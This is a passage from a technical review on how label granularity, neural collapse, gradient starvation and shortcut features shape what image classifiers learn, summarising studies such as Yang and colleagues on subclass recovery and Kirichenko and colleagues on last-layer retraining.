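The pretraining images are the same in the first six rows, so the fall of almost ten points comes from the labels. With 519 labels or fewer, the network did worse than one trained on ImageNet alone, although ImageNet21k has about ten times as many images. But these rows don't test the theorem directly, because the theorem is about a final task with coarse classes, while a network pretrained on 38 labels has to learn 1,000 finer ones afterwards. The first three rows are a closer test, and in them the finest labels scored 2.25 points higher than 2,281 labels did.

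A second experiment used iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things whose labels follow a biological hierarchy. The final task was to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. Pretraining used the same photographs with different labels, while the baseline used the 11 broad labels in both phases of training. Finer pretraining labels reduced the error up to about a thousand labels, after which the error rose again. It was very high when every photograph had its own label.

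The meaning of the labels mattered as well as their number. Random labels did worst. Labels made by automatically clustering the photographs worked better when each of the 11 groups was clustered separately than when clusters could span groups.

In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) found that the benefit of fine labels can fade as the number of coarse labels grows. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. They trained networks on either the superclasses or the classes, and always tested them on the superclasses.

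| Superclasses included | Coarse training | Fine training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.53% | 83.22% | 2.69 |
| 10 | 81.42% | 83.44% | 2.02 |
| 15 | 85.14% | 85.30% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 85.04% | 85.05% | 0.01 |

Their explanation is that a network can solve a task with few classes using few features. If every cat in the training set has visible whiskers and no dog does, whiskers are enough, and the network fails on a test picture of a cat with hidden whiskers. Breed labels make it learn about ears and tails too. With 15 or more superclasses, the coarse task may already require most of the useful features. However, each row also adds images and changes which superclasses are in the task, so the number of superclasses isn't the only difference. Chen and colleagues expect the benefit to disappear at different points in different datasets.

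The quality of the fine labels also matters. Chen and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested how well they distinguished animals from vehicles. Fine labels raised accuracy from 98.42% to 99.20%. Randomising the fine labels within each broad class with a probability of 3% reduced the gain from 0.78 points to 0.13, and a probability of 10% turned it into a loss of 0.30 points.

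Accuracy is only indirect evidence about features. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) tested the representation more directly by measuring how often an image and its nearest neighbour belonged to the same class among ImageNet's 1,000. A network trained on only 11 coarse classes did worse on this test than MoCo, a self-supervised method that learns to distinguish individual images. Adding the 11 coarse labels to MoCo's training raised its score from 42.8% to 51.4%. Coarse labels alone therefore taught fine distinctions poorly, but they improved a representation that was also trained to tell individual images apart.

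Coarse training can also reorganise a representation, not only remove details from it. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* derived four broad classes from the main directions of variation in a 1,000-class network. The four classes overlapped in a plot of that network's two strongest directions, but a new network trained on the four labels separated them. Keeping only the strongest directions of the 1,000-class network didn't reproduce the new network's resemblance to recordings from visual cortex. The four-way distinction was present in both networks but much more prominent in the one trained on it.

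### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme case of shared labels merging representations. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They continued training networks that already classified every training example correctly, and found that the last hidden layer's representations of examples with the same label moved closer and closer to their average.

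To measure this, let h_i^(c) be the representation of training example i in class c, μ_c the average for that class, μ_G the average over all examples, C the number of classes and n_c the number of examples in class c. The variation within and between classes is

Σ_W = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_i (h_i^(c) − μ_c)(h_i^(c) − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = (1/C) Σ_c (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

and the first measure of collapse compares the two:

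NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division for matrices, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. NC1 goes to zero as the variation within classes becomes negligible compared with the distances between classes.

The second measure concerns the arrangement of the class averages. Let M be the matrix whose rows are μ_c − μ_G. Then

NC2 = ‖ MMᵀ/‖MMᵀ‖ − (1/√(C−1)) (I − (1/C) 11ᵀ) ‖

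where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. NC2 is zero when the centred class averages all have the same length and every pair forms the same angle. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Two classes then point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and in general the cosine between any two is −1/(C−1). Two further properties complete the picture: the output weights for each class line up with its average, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

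Under complete neural collapse, a network trained on breed and vehicle labels would put the average poodle exactly as far from the average beagle as from the average bus. If the labels were only "dog" and "cat", every dog in the training set would land on the same point, and the last layer would keep no information about its ears or coat.

Theorists have proved that collapse is optimal in a simplified model that treats each example's last-layer representation as a free variable. This model includes the labels but not the photographs. A real network has to compute its representations from the photographs, so the model can't show whether those representations preserve similarities between inputs.

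### Why a small NC1 can hide a subclass

Imagine a last layer with a single unit and two classes, whose averages are +1 and −1. Each class has two equally common subclasses, at 0.01 on either side of the average. The dogs are at 0.99 (beagles) and 1.01 (poodles), and the cats are at −0.99 and −1.01. The overall average is 0, so the variance between classes is 1. The variance within each class is 0.01² = 0.0001, which gives

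NC1 = ½ × 0.0001/1 = 0.00005

By this measure the classes have almost completely collapsed, and NC2 is exactly zero. Breed explains only about 0.01% of the variance in the representation, but a threshold at 1 still separates the poodles from the beagles perfectly.

How easily subclasses can be decoded depends on the gap between them relative to the scatter inside each one. If all deviations from the class averages shrink to a tenth of their size, NC1 falls by a factor of 100, but poodles and beagles remain exactly as easy to separate. A steady fall in NC1 therefore doesn't show that information about subclasses is disappearing, though that information would become harder to use when there is noise, as in the skewed network of the previous section.

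### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether real networks behave like this example. They took CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and merged the classes in pairs without regard to meaning: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the five merged labels and continued long after it classified the training set perfectly.

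NC1 and NC2 both fell as expected. To see what structure remained, Yang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between the representations of every pair of original classes. Early in training, the representations formed ten groups that matched the original classes, although the network had never seen those labels. The representations of airplanes and dogs moved close together only later. At the end, an airplane was still closer to other airplanes than to dogs, and plots of each merged class showed two well-separated clusters. This structure persisted when training continued for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

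Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. They reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, and split each merged class into two clusters. Next they trained a linear classifier on the original representations, using the clusters as labels. On new photographs it identified the ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

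The procedure has to be told that each merged class has two parts, and someone has to match the clusters to class names at the end. Yang and colleagues tried the possible matches and reported the best. Two clusters in each of five merged classes can be matched in only 32 ways, so picking the best match can't explain such high accuracy. Because the test used new photographs, the accuracy also shows that the network had learned something general about airplanes and dogs.

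They also did the reverse, randomly splitting each class into two, such as "cat 1" and "cat 2". Again, ten groups formed early in training. By the end, the network had largely separated the 20 labels, but the two halves of each original class remained closer to each other than to other classes. In both experiments, similarities between the photographs shaped the representation first, and the labels changed it later without erasing the earlier structure.

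Merged classes separated less completely when they resembled each other. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100. Within one superclass of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, but both stayed separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among invertebrates, crabs mixed with lobsters, while the other three classes were more distinct. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes into 20 superclasses at random, the network separated the members of each superclass much better.

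Whether a network keeps subclasses apart also depends on its architecture. DenseNet, another image network, separated the subclasses of the merged CIFAR-10 labels, but VGG, an older design, did not. Some learning rates and amounts of weight decay also produced clearer clusters than others. A network trained on coarse labels therefore may not retain the finer classes in its last layer.

Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs form four clouds of points with centres at right angles to each other, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. After training, hidden representations from the same cloud are much closer to each other than to those from the other cloud with the same label. The proof shows that the hidden units become more correlated with the centres of the clouds than with the noise in individual examples. The proof requires far more input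 dimensions than examples, a condition CIFAR-10 doesn't meet.

### Whether the two lines of evidence conflict

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues make opposite assumptions about what the subclasses have in common. In Hong's model, every easy picture of a dog contains the same dog feature, so the network can stop after learning it. In Yang's, the two clouds with the same label have centres at right angles and no feature in common, so the network has to respond to both. The experiments differ in a similar way. Airplanes and dogs share no obvious visual feature that cats and ships lack, so a network must detect each separately to give the label "airplane or dog". Animals in a natural superclass are more likely to share a feature that is sufficient for the label.

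The number of subclasses also differs. Hong's argument depends on each subclass feature being k times rarer than the shared one, where k grows with input size. When two classes share a label, as in the merged CIFAR-10, the ratio is only two. The two groups also measured different things. A network might fail on Hong's hard images, which require it to use a weak feature in its output, and still pass Yang's test, which only requires the feature to be decodable.

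The need to detect each subclass doesn't fully explain why the last layer keeps them apart. A single hidden unit could add up the evidence for airplanes and the evidence for dogs, and respond the same way to both. In the minimum-norm linear networks of Braun and colleagues, two inputs with nothing in common except their label do produce the same hidden response. VGG is trained on the same merged task as ResNet, yet its last layer doesn't show the subclasses. The task implies only that some layer must contain enough information to recognise both kinds of image. Whether this information reaches the last layer depends on the architecture and on how training proceeds.

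The CIFAR-100 comparison fits this explanation, since both networks had 20 labels with five classes each and only the grouping differed. But bicycles and motorcycles look alike, so a network might have trouble separating them under any labels. Yang and colleagues judged the clusters by eye from t-SNE plots. A stronger test would compare probe accuracies for each pair of classes across networks trained on natural superclasses, random superclasses and all 100 labels. If the network trained on all 100 labels separated bicycles from motorcycles much better than the one trained on natural superclasses, the shared label would be the likely cause of the poor separation.

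Chen and colleagues provide a rough version of this comparison for CIFAR-10. They plotted the representations of test images from a network trained only on the labels "animal" and "vehicle", and the classes within each group ran together. In a network trained on all ten labels, the classes formed separate clusters. Yang and colleagues merged the same ten classes into arbitrary groups and found that the classes still formed separate clusters. The networks and training settings were not identical, and the evidence again comes from plots, but the results differ in the direction the shared-feature explanation predicts.

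The accuracy gains from fine labels are harder to interpret because they are largest for arbitrary groupings, where one might expect the smallest gains if those groupings already force a network to learn the subclasses. Chen and colleagues regrouped the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in several ways. Fine labels added 0.78 points when the groups were animals and vehicles, but 2.78 points when one group consisted of planes, cars, cats and deer and the other contained everything else.

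Pirovano and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller networks. Fine labels never helped the networks separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, but consistently helped them separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. The researchers explain this by what they call boundary redundancy. Separating animals from vehicles doesn't require a boundary between cats and dogs, so learning one is an unnecessary burden. The network does need that boundary to separate the mixed groups, and fine labels mark it directly.

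They checked this explanation on artificial data, with points on concentric circles whose coarse labels alternated from one circle to the next. When each circle had its own fine label, the fine and coarse tasks required the same boundaries, and fine labels helped when data was scarce and never did harm. As more points on each circle had another subclass's label, fine labels helped less, and with enough data they did harm.

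A gain in coarse accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much fine labels change the features. For natural groups, fine labels may add many features but barely affect coarse accuracy, because the coarse task doesn't need those features. For mixed groups, fine labels may mostly help the network find features that the coarse task needs anyway. Coarse-trained networks also make more mistakes on mixed groups, which leaves more room for improvement.

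The effect of fine labels also depends on the size of the network relative to the dataset. In Pirovano's small networks, fine labels tended to help when there were many parameters for each training example and to hurt when there were few. This trend sometimes reversed in the much larger AlexNet, and Pirovano and colleagues have no full explanation.

### What networks learn from random labels

Random labels are the extreme case of arbitrary grouping. Images that share a label have nothing in common that sets them apart from the rest, so the network has to recognise each one individually. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image networks can fit completely random labels on their training set.

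In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, however, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that a VGG16 network first trained on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images learned a second task faster, in some settings, than a network that started from scratch. The second task used 25,000 different images with either real or new random labels. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can itself speed up later learning, but the advantage remained when they scaled the weights back to their original size between the two tasks. They also avoided using altered copies of the images, which would have trained the network to ignore the alterations.

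Part of the benefit comes from the first layer. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs and initial weights with no preferred direction, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights over many training runs has the same principal directions as the covariance matrix of the inputs. The proof relies on symmetry. Flipping the data along one of its principal directions does not change the distribution of the data, the initial weights or the random labels. The trained weights must then have the same symmetry, which rules out any other set of directions. The result holds for any number of random labels and any learning rate.

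The symmetry doesn't determine how strongly the weights vary along each direction. In an experiment with artificial data, the weights varied most along directions where the data had intermediate variance, and less along those where it had the lowest or highest variance.

Maennel and colleagues observed nearly the same alignment in convolutional networks trained on real photographs, with both real and random labels. They suggest this is because the first layer processes tiny patches, perhaps three pixels by three, which contain almost no information about the label. The label scheme may therefore have little effect on which directions the first layer represents, even if it strongly affects the last layer.

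Pretraining on random labels can also do harm. It made VGG16 learn more slowly afterwards when the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes were changed. Maennel and colleagues traced this to the later layers, which had become so specialised to the first set of images that many of their ReLU units stayed at zero on new ones. When the second phase used real labels, final test accuracy was lower than without pretraining in both settings, including the one where learning was faster.

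### How far collapse extends

Most results on neural collapse concern training images, whereas probes and other interpretability tools usually examine new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured collapse on both in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. A ResNet-18 showed collapse on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on test images. They argue that full collapse on new images is unrealistic as a general rule, because if every new image landed on the point for its correct class, a network trained on ten examples would already be as good a classifier as the data allows.

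In one set of experiments, larger training sets led to less collapse on the training images and more on the test images. In some cases, networks with more collapse also had worse features for a new task. One would expect this if collapse weakens distinctions that the original labels didn't require.

Hui and colleagues also noticed that VGG networks retained some variation within classes even late in training. Yang and colleagues found no subclass clusters in VGG. If the two observations apply to the same networks, then the remaining variation is not mainly about subclasses, and neither a high nor a low NC1 indicates whether a network has learned fine features.

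*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that collapse describes the best possible solutions for balanced classes under the usual loss, but that standard training doesn't enforce it. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls together examples with the same label, can bring networks closer to collapse, but it may also lose features that distinguish subclasses. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) extends measures of collapse to broader categories than the training labels, so researchers can follow both "dog" and "poodle" in the same network.

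In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) studied how the numbers used to encode labels affect the arrangement of class averages. They used the simplified model with free representations, a squared-error loss, and labels such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). As they increased the penalty on the output layer's bias, the constant added to each output, the class averages moved from a simplex frame to right angles. With two classes, the cosine between the averages would rise from −1 to 0, even though the labels and data stayed the same. Subtracting the overall average removes this difference. Anyone comparing label schemes by raw cosines should therefore check that the bias penalty was the same.

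Language models meet few of the usual conditions for collapse. Predicting the next word is a form of classification, with every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories. The vocabulary had 29,233 classes, but the models' last layers had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few for a simplex frame, which requires at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. Some words are also far more common than others, and the same text can have several plausible continuations. In these stories, "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma about three-quarters of the time, so no model can predict every next word correctly.

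Larger models with longer training nevertheless moved towards collapse, as variation within classes fell and the class averages spread out more evenly. Models closer to collapse also predicted new text better, even among models that differed only in their random seeds. Wu and Papyan tested the models on the task they were trained for, whereas Hui and colleagues' finding that more collapse can make features worse referred to a new task. A representation organised around the next word may be excellent for predicting it but a weak source of distinctions that rarely affect it.

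## Which of several predictive features a network learns

Even under a fixed label scheme, several features of an input may predict the label. Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, has two labels, "waterbird" and "landbird". About 95% of the training birds have a matching background, water or land, so a network could reach about 95% training accuracy from the background alone. In ImageNet, an outline, a patch of fur or a sofa might each suggest "cat".

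The core feature is the one the designer intends the network to use. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the labels in the training data but fails elsewhere. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird is more predictive than the background, but networks often rely on the background.

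### How one feature starves another

Suppose a network's output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two features and the label y is +1 or −1. With the loss log(1 + e^(−yf)), each example changes w₂ in proportion to

y x₂ / (1 + e^(yf))

The features x₁ and x₂ compete because both contribute to f, which appears in the denominator. Once x₁ produces the right answers, little error is left for x₂ to reduce.

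Suppose x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, so that both features match the label in every example but x₁ is three times as large. If both weights start at zero, w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂. When they reach 1.2 and 0.4, yf is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, the network gives the right label a probability of 98%, and the gradient has fallen to 1/28 of its initial value. With the same weights, that probability would be 97% using x₁ alone and only 60% using x₂ alone. If x₁ had been absent from the start, the same amount of training in small steps would have brought w₂ to about 1.6 instead of 0.4, and its gradient would still be about a third of its initial value.

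In a deep network, a feature's availability also depends on whether it can be decoded from the earlier layers before training. If colour is already decodable, the network can use it by increasing a few weights in the last layer. A feature that isn't decodable requires changes in earlier layers first, and by the time those changes begin, using colour may have already removed most of the error that would drive them.

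*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a shortcut to get ahead early in training:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature.

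There are reasons to think this is often more than a delay. In the example above, both weights keep growing, but ever more slowly, and x₁ always contributes nine times as much to the output as x₂. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the crescents, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

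They also proved that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. The proof covers very wide networks with two classes and two weakly coupled features, where a "feature" is a mathematical direction and not necessarily something like shape. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². This keeps the network from becoming extremely confident from one feature alone, so some gradient remains for the others. On the crescents, spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary.

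Cross-entropy loss isn't essential to the lasting effect. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks with squared error, on data that forms clusters. If the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles, the trained network gives the direction of a cluster a weight of size

π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose each class has a large cluster with the shortcut (π = 0.45) and a small one without it (π = 0.05). With σ² = 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If the clusters had no internal variance, both weights would be 1, and the imbalance in the data would affect only the speed of learning.

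### Experiments with controlled features

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which features networks represent by making images in which they controlled every relevant feature. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. Each image in their Navon dataset shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The large letter is treated as the shape and the small one as the texture. Hermann and Lampinen trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one feature while the others varied independently, then fitted linear probes for all the features.

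The untrained networks already carried much of this information. Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. On the Navon images, probes on that layer identified both the large and the small letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless its decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. It made the irrelevant features harder to decode, but probes could still decode them above chance.

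In another version, two features each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red, so a network could use either shape or colour. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape, and shape was much more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, training made the less decodable feature even harder to decode.

Partial correlation with the label had surprisingly little effect on how decodable a feature became. When another feature determined the label, the correlated feature generally stayed as decodable as it was before training or became less so. Training made it slightly more decodable only when it matched the label about 90% of the time.

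Hermann and Lampinen varied difficulty more precisely, using inputs of 32 binary digits. Sixteen of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, which is 1 when exactly one of two particular digits is 1. Neither digit alone gives any information about this feature, so a linear classifier can't extract it from the input. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%.

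The supplement to *What shapes feature representations?* follows the training of networks whose easy feature had a predictivity of only 0.65. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, but the hard one only at chance. The networks learned the easy feature first, and its decodability and use both rose sharply. Both measures fell as the networks learned the hard feature, though not to chance. Even then, the networks used the hard feature less than 80% of the time.

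When the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.8, the networks relied on it more than on the hard feature, whose predictivity was still 0.9. Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it, and nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did little better than linear ones. A probe could decode a single input digit with about 80% accuracy, even when the digit was part of a feature that was useless for the task. The networks had kept much of the raw information but had not combined the digits into the feature.

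At 0.65, the easy feature's advantage came mainly early in training, while at 0.8 it lasted. But the networks trained on only 256 examples, and 10% of the labels contradicted even the more predictive feature. The networks may have memorised many of these exceptions, and a larger dataset might have favoured the hard feature.

Hard features also led to less consistent representations. Pairs of networks were compared using a similarity score where 1 means identical arrangements of the inputs. The average score was 0.624 for pairs that had learned shape, 0.408 for pairs that had learned texture, and 0.619 for untrained pairs. A network trained on one feature was more similar to an untrained network than to a network trained on another feature. One reason hard features led to less consistent representations may be that they allow more solutions. Two hidden units can compute the hard binary feature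 by detecting "both digits" and "at least one digit", or by each detecting one of the two valid combinations. These two solutions have a similarity of −0.8.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues then varied availability and predictivity separately. Each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, one larger than the other, and both colours predicted the label. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object's colour, even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background. Networks may therefore rely on backgrounds partly because they cover a large area.

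In their experiments with simpler inputs, greater depth and nonlinear units increased reliance on shortcuts. They also proved that two-layer ReLU networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features, while linear networks don't. This seems to conflict with the result of Lim and colleagues. But the proof assumes that the data varies little within each class, and Lim and colleagues found that the imbalance in linear networks disappears under such a condition.

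### Texture and shape in ImageNet networks

The networks in the Trifeature experiments favoured shape over texture, but the best-known finding about ImageNet networks is that they favour texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) transferred the texture of elephant skin onto a photograph of a cat, and a ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Shape bias is measured across many such images as the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 95%, and a standard ResNet-50 about 21%.

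The architecture doesn't make a network rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the textures of ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen ones, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

Milder changes to the training images also affect whether networks prefer shape or texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that aggressive random cropping strengthened the preference for texture. A small crop can cut off an object's outline but still show its texture. Blurring, which removes fine texture, shifted networks towards shape. They also found that shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network, so the network had information about shape even though its answers favoured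 texture.

More recent work casts doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the second object's texture covers the background of the artificial images and often includes parts of that object's outline. The people in the original study also chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to look at shape. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

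Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, and smoothed surfaces to reduce texture. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
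|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. The modern version has the same architecture but was trained for longer with stronger augmentation, and it performed much better on shuffled pieces. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity, since certain augmentations also break up the image. CLIP came closest to people, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to its training on captions. But DeiT, which was trained on class labels, came almost as close, so the table is weak evidence for an effect of language. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images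 relied more on texture.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built cleaner images that isolate either shape or texture, and considered the network's full ranking of possible answers. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks, preference for shape was stronger after contrastive training, stylised images or augmentations that distort texture. Newer models trained on far more data, including OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and the self-supervised DINOv2, also preferred shape.

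The new test measures shape on objects such as clocks and texture on others such as strawberries. A network can therefore score well on both, and the test doesn't show which cue the network would use when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that each training method had the effect they expected.

Ordinary networks still favour texture on the older kind of test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this for standard image networks, and reports that they shift markedly towards shape when language guides their training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90 by starting training with images that imitate an infant's poor eyesight. Reduced contrast contributed much more than blur. *Learning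 More by Seeing Less* (2025) reports a similar shift from pretraining on line drawings. The old score exaggerates how much ordinary networks depend on texture, but all three studies found that training can change how a network answers when shape and texture conflict.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds. They tested it on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the group where the network did worst.

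| Training birds with a matching background | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The correlation in the training data strongly affected how much the networks causally relied on the background, but hardly affected how well they recognised birds without it, so the bird's features remained available.

Kirichenko and colleagues then corrected the networks' answers without changing these features. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

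1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new linear classifier on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the pictures showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst group there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method also helped on two text datasets, one about contradictions between sentences and one about toxic comments. Average accuracy usually fell a little, because the shortcut helps on data like the training set.

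The gradient example helps explain why networks learn the core feature at all. Suppose x₁ is the shortcut and has the wrong sign in 5% of the examples. At the weights reached earlier, 1.2 and 0.4, the network gets these examples badly wrong, so each produces a large gradient. Together they supply about three-quarters of the gradient on w₂, the core feature's weight, and they also push w₁ down. A few exceptions to the shortcut can therefore keep the network learning the core feature.

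Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining sometimes helps even when the new data seems as unbalanced as the old. They found that retraining helped when the new data had a better balance of groups than the training set, but not when the balance was the same. Some methods that seemed to work without group labels had improved the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the original network got wrong. The researchers had first suspected neural collapse, but the networks didn't collapse within the usual training time on four standard datasets. Collapse would have drawn the network's representations of each class's training images towards an average dominated by birds with matching backgrounds, so a last layer fitted to them might have handled birds with mismatched backgrounds badly.

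### When recovery fails

A new last layer can recover the core feature only if the earlier layers encode it in a form that layer can use. To test harder cases, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on images with two halves. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the shortcut matched 95% or 99% of the training labels, a linear classifier on the networks' features could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

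When the match was perfect, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. The digits and clothes could still be recovered with high accuracy, but the cars and trucks could not. With no exceptions in the training data, the networks did not need to learn the harder feature, and photographs of vehicles are much harder to classify than a 0 or a 1. The 100% version of Waterbirds did not have this problem because the network had already learned about birds from ImageNet.

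This makes the disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen smaller than it first appears. In most of the work on last-layer retraining, the core feature predicts every label, and a few examples contradict the shortcut. In the binary tasks, the hard feature failed to predict 10% of the labels, and the network had no earlier training in which to learn it. Both groups found that a network can rely mainly on one feature and still represent another, but the binary tasks show that it may not compute the second feature at all.

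Retraining only the last layer can also recover a feature partially. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on stylised pictures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on them, which raised it to 81.4%. The earlier layers of the two networks must therefore represent shape and texture differently, at least in what a linear classifier can extract from them.

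Improved accuracy on the worst group doesn't guarantee that a network has stopped using a shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the network susceptible to spurious features. Building a balanced dataset also usually requires knowing what the shortcut is.

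## Label hierarchies and human similarity judgements

Balancing a dataset changes which features predict the labels. A designer can also change the labels themselves, adding information that ordinary labels lack about how the classes are related, for instance that a poodle is more like a terrier than a lorry.

### Distances between labels

Suppose a network has to recognise poodles, terriers and lorries. The usual targets are one-hot, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class: (1, 0, 0) for a poodle, (0, 1, 0) for a terrier and (0, 0, 1) for a lorry. The distance between any two of these is √2, so the poodle target is no closer to the terrier target than to the lorry target. The cross-entropy loss does not reflect the relations between classes either, because with these targets it depends only on the probability given to the right class.

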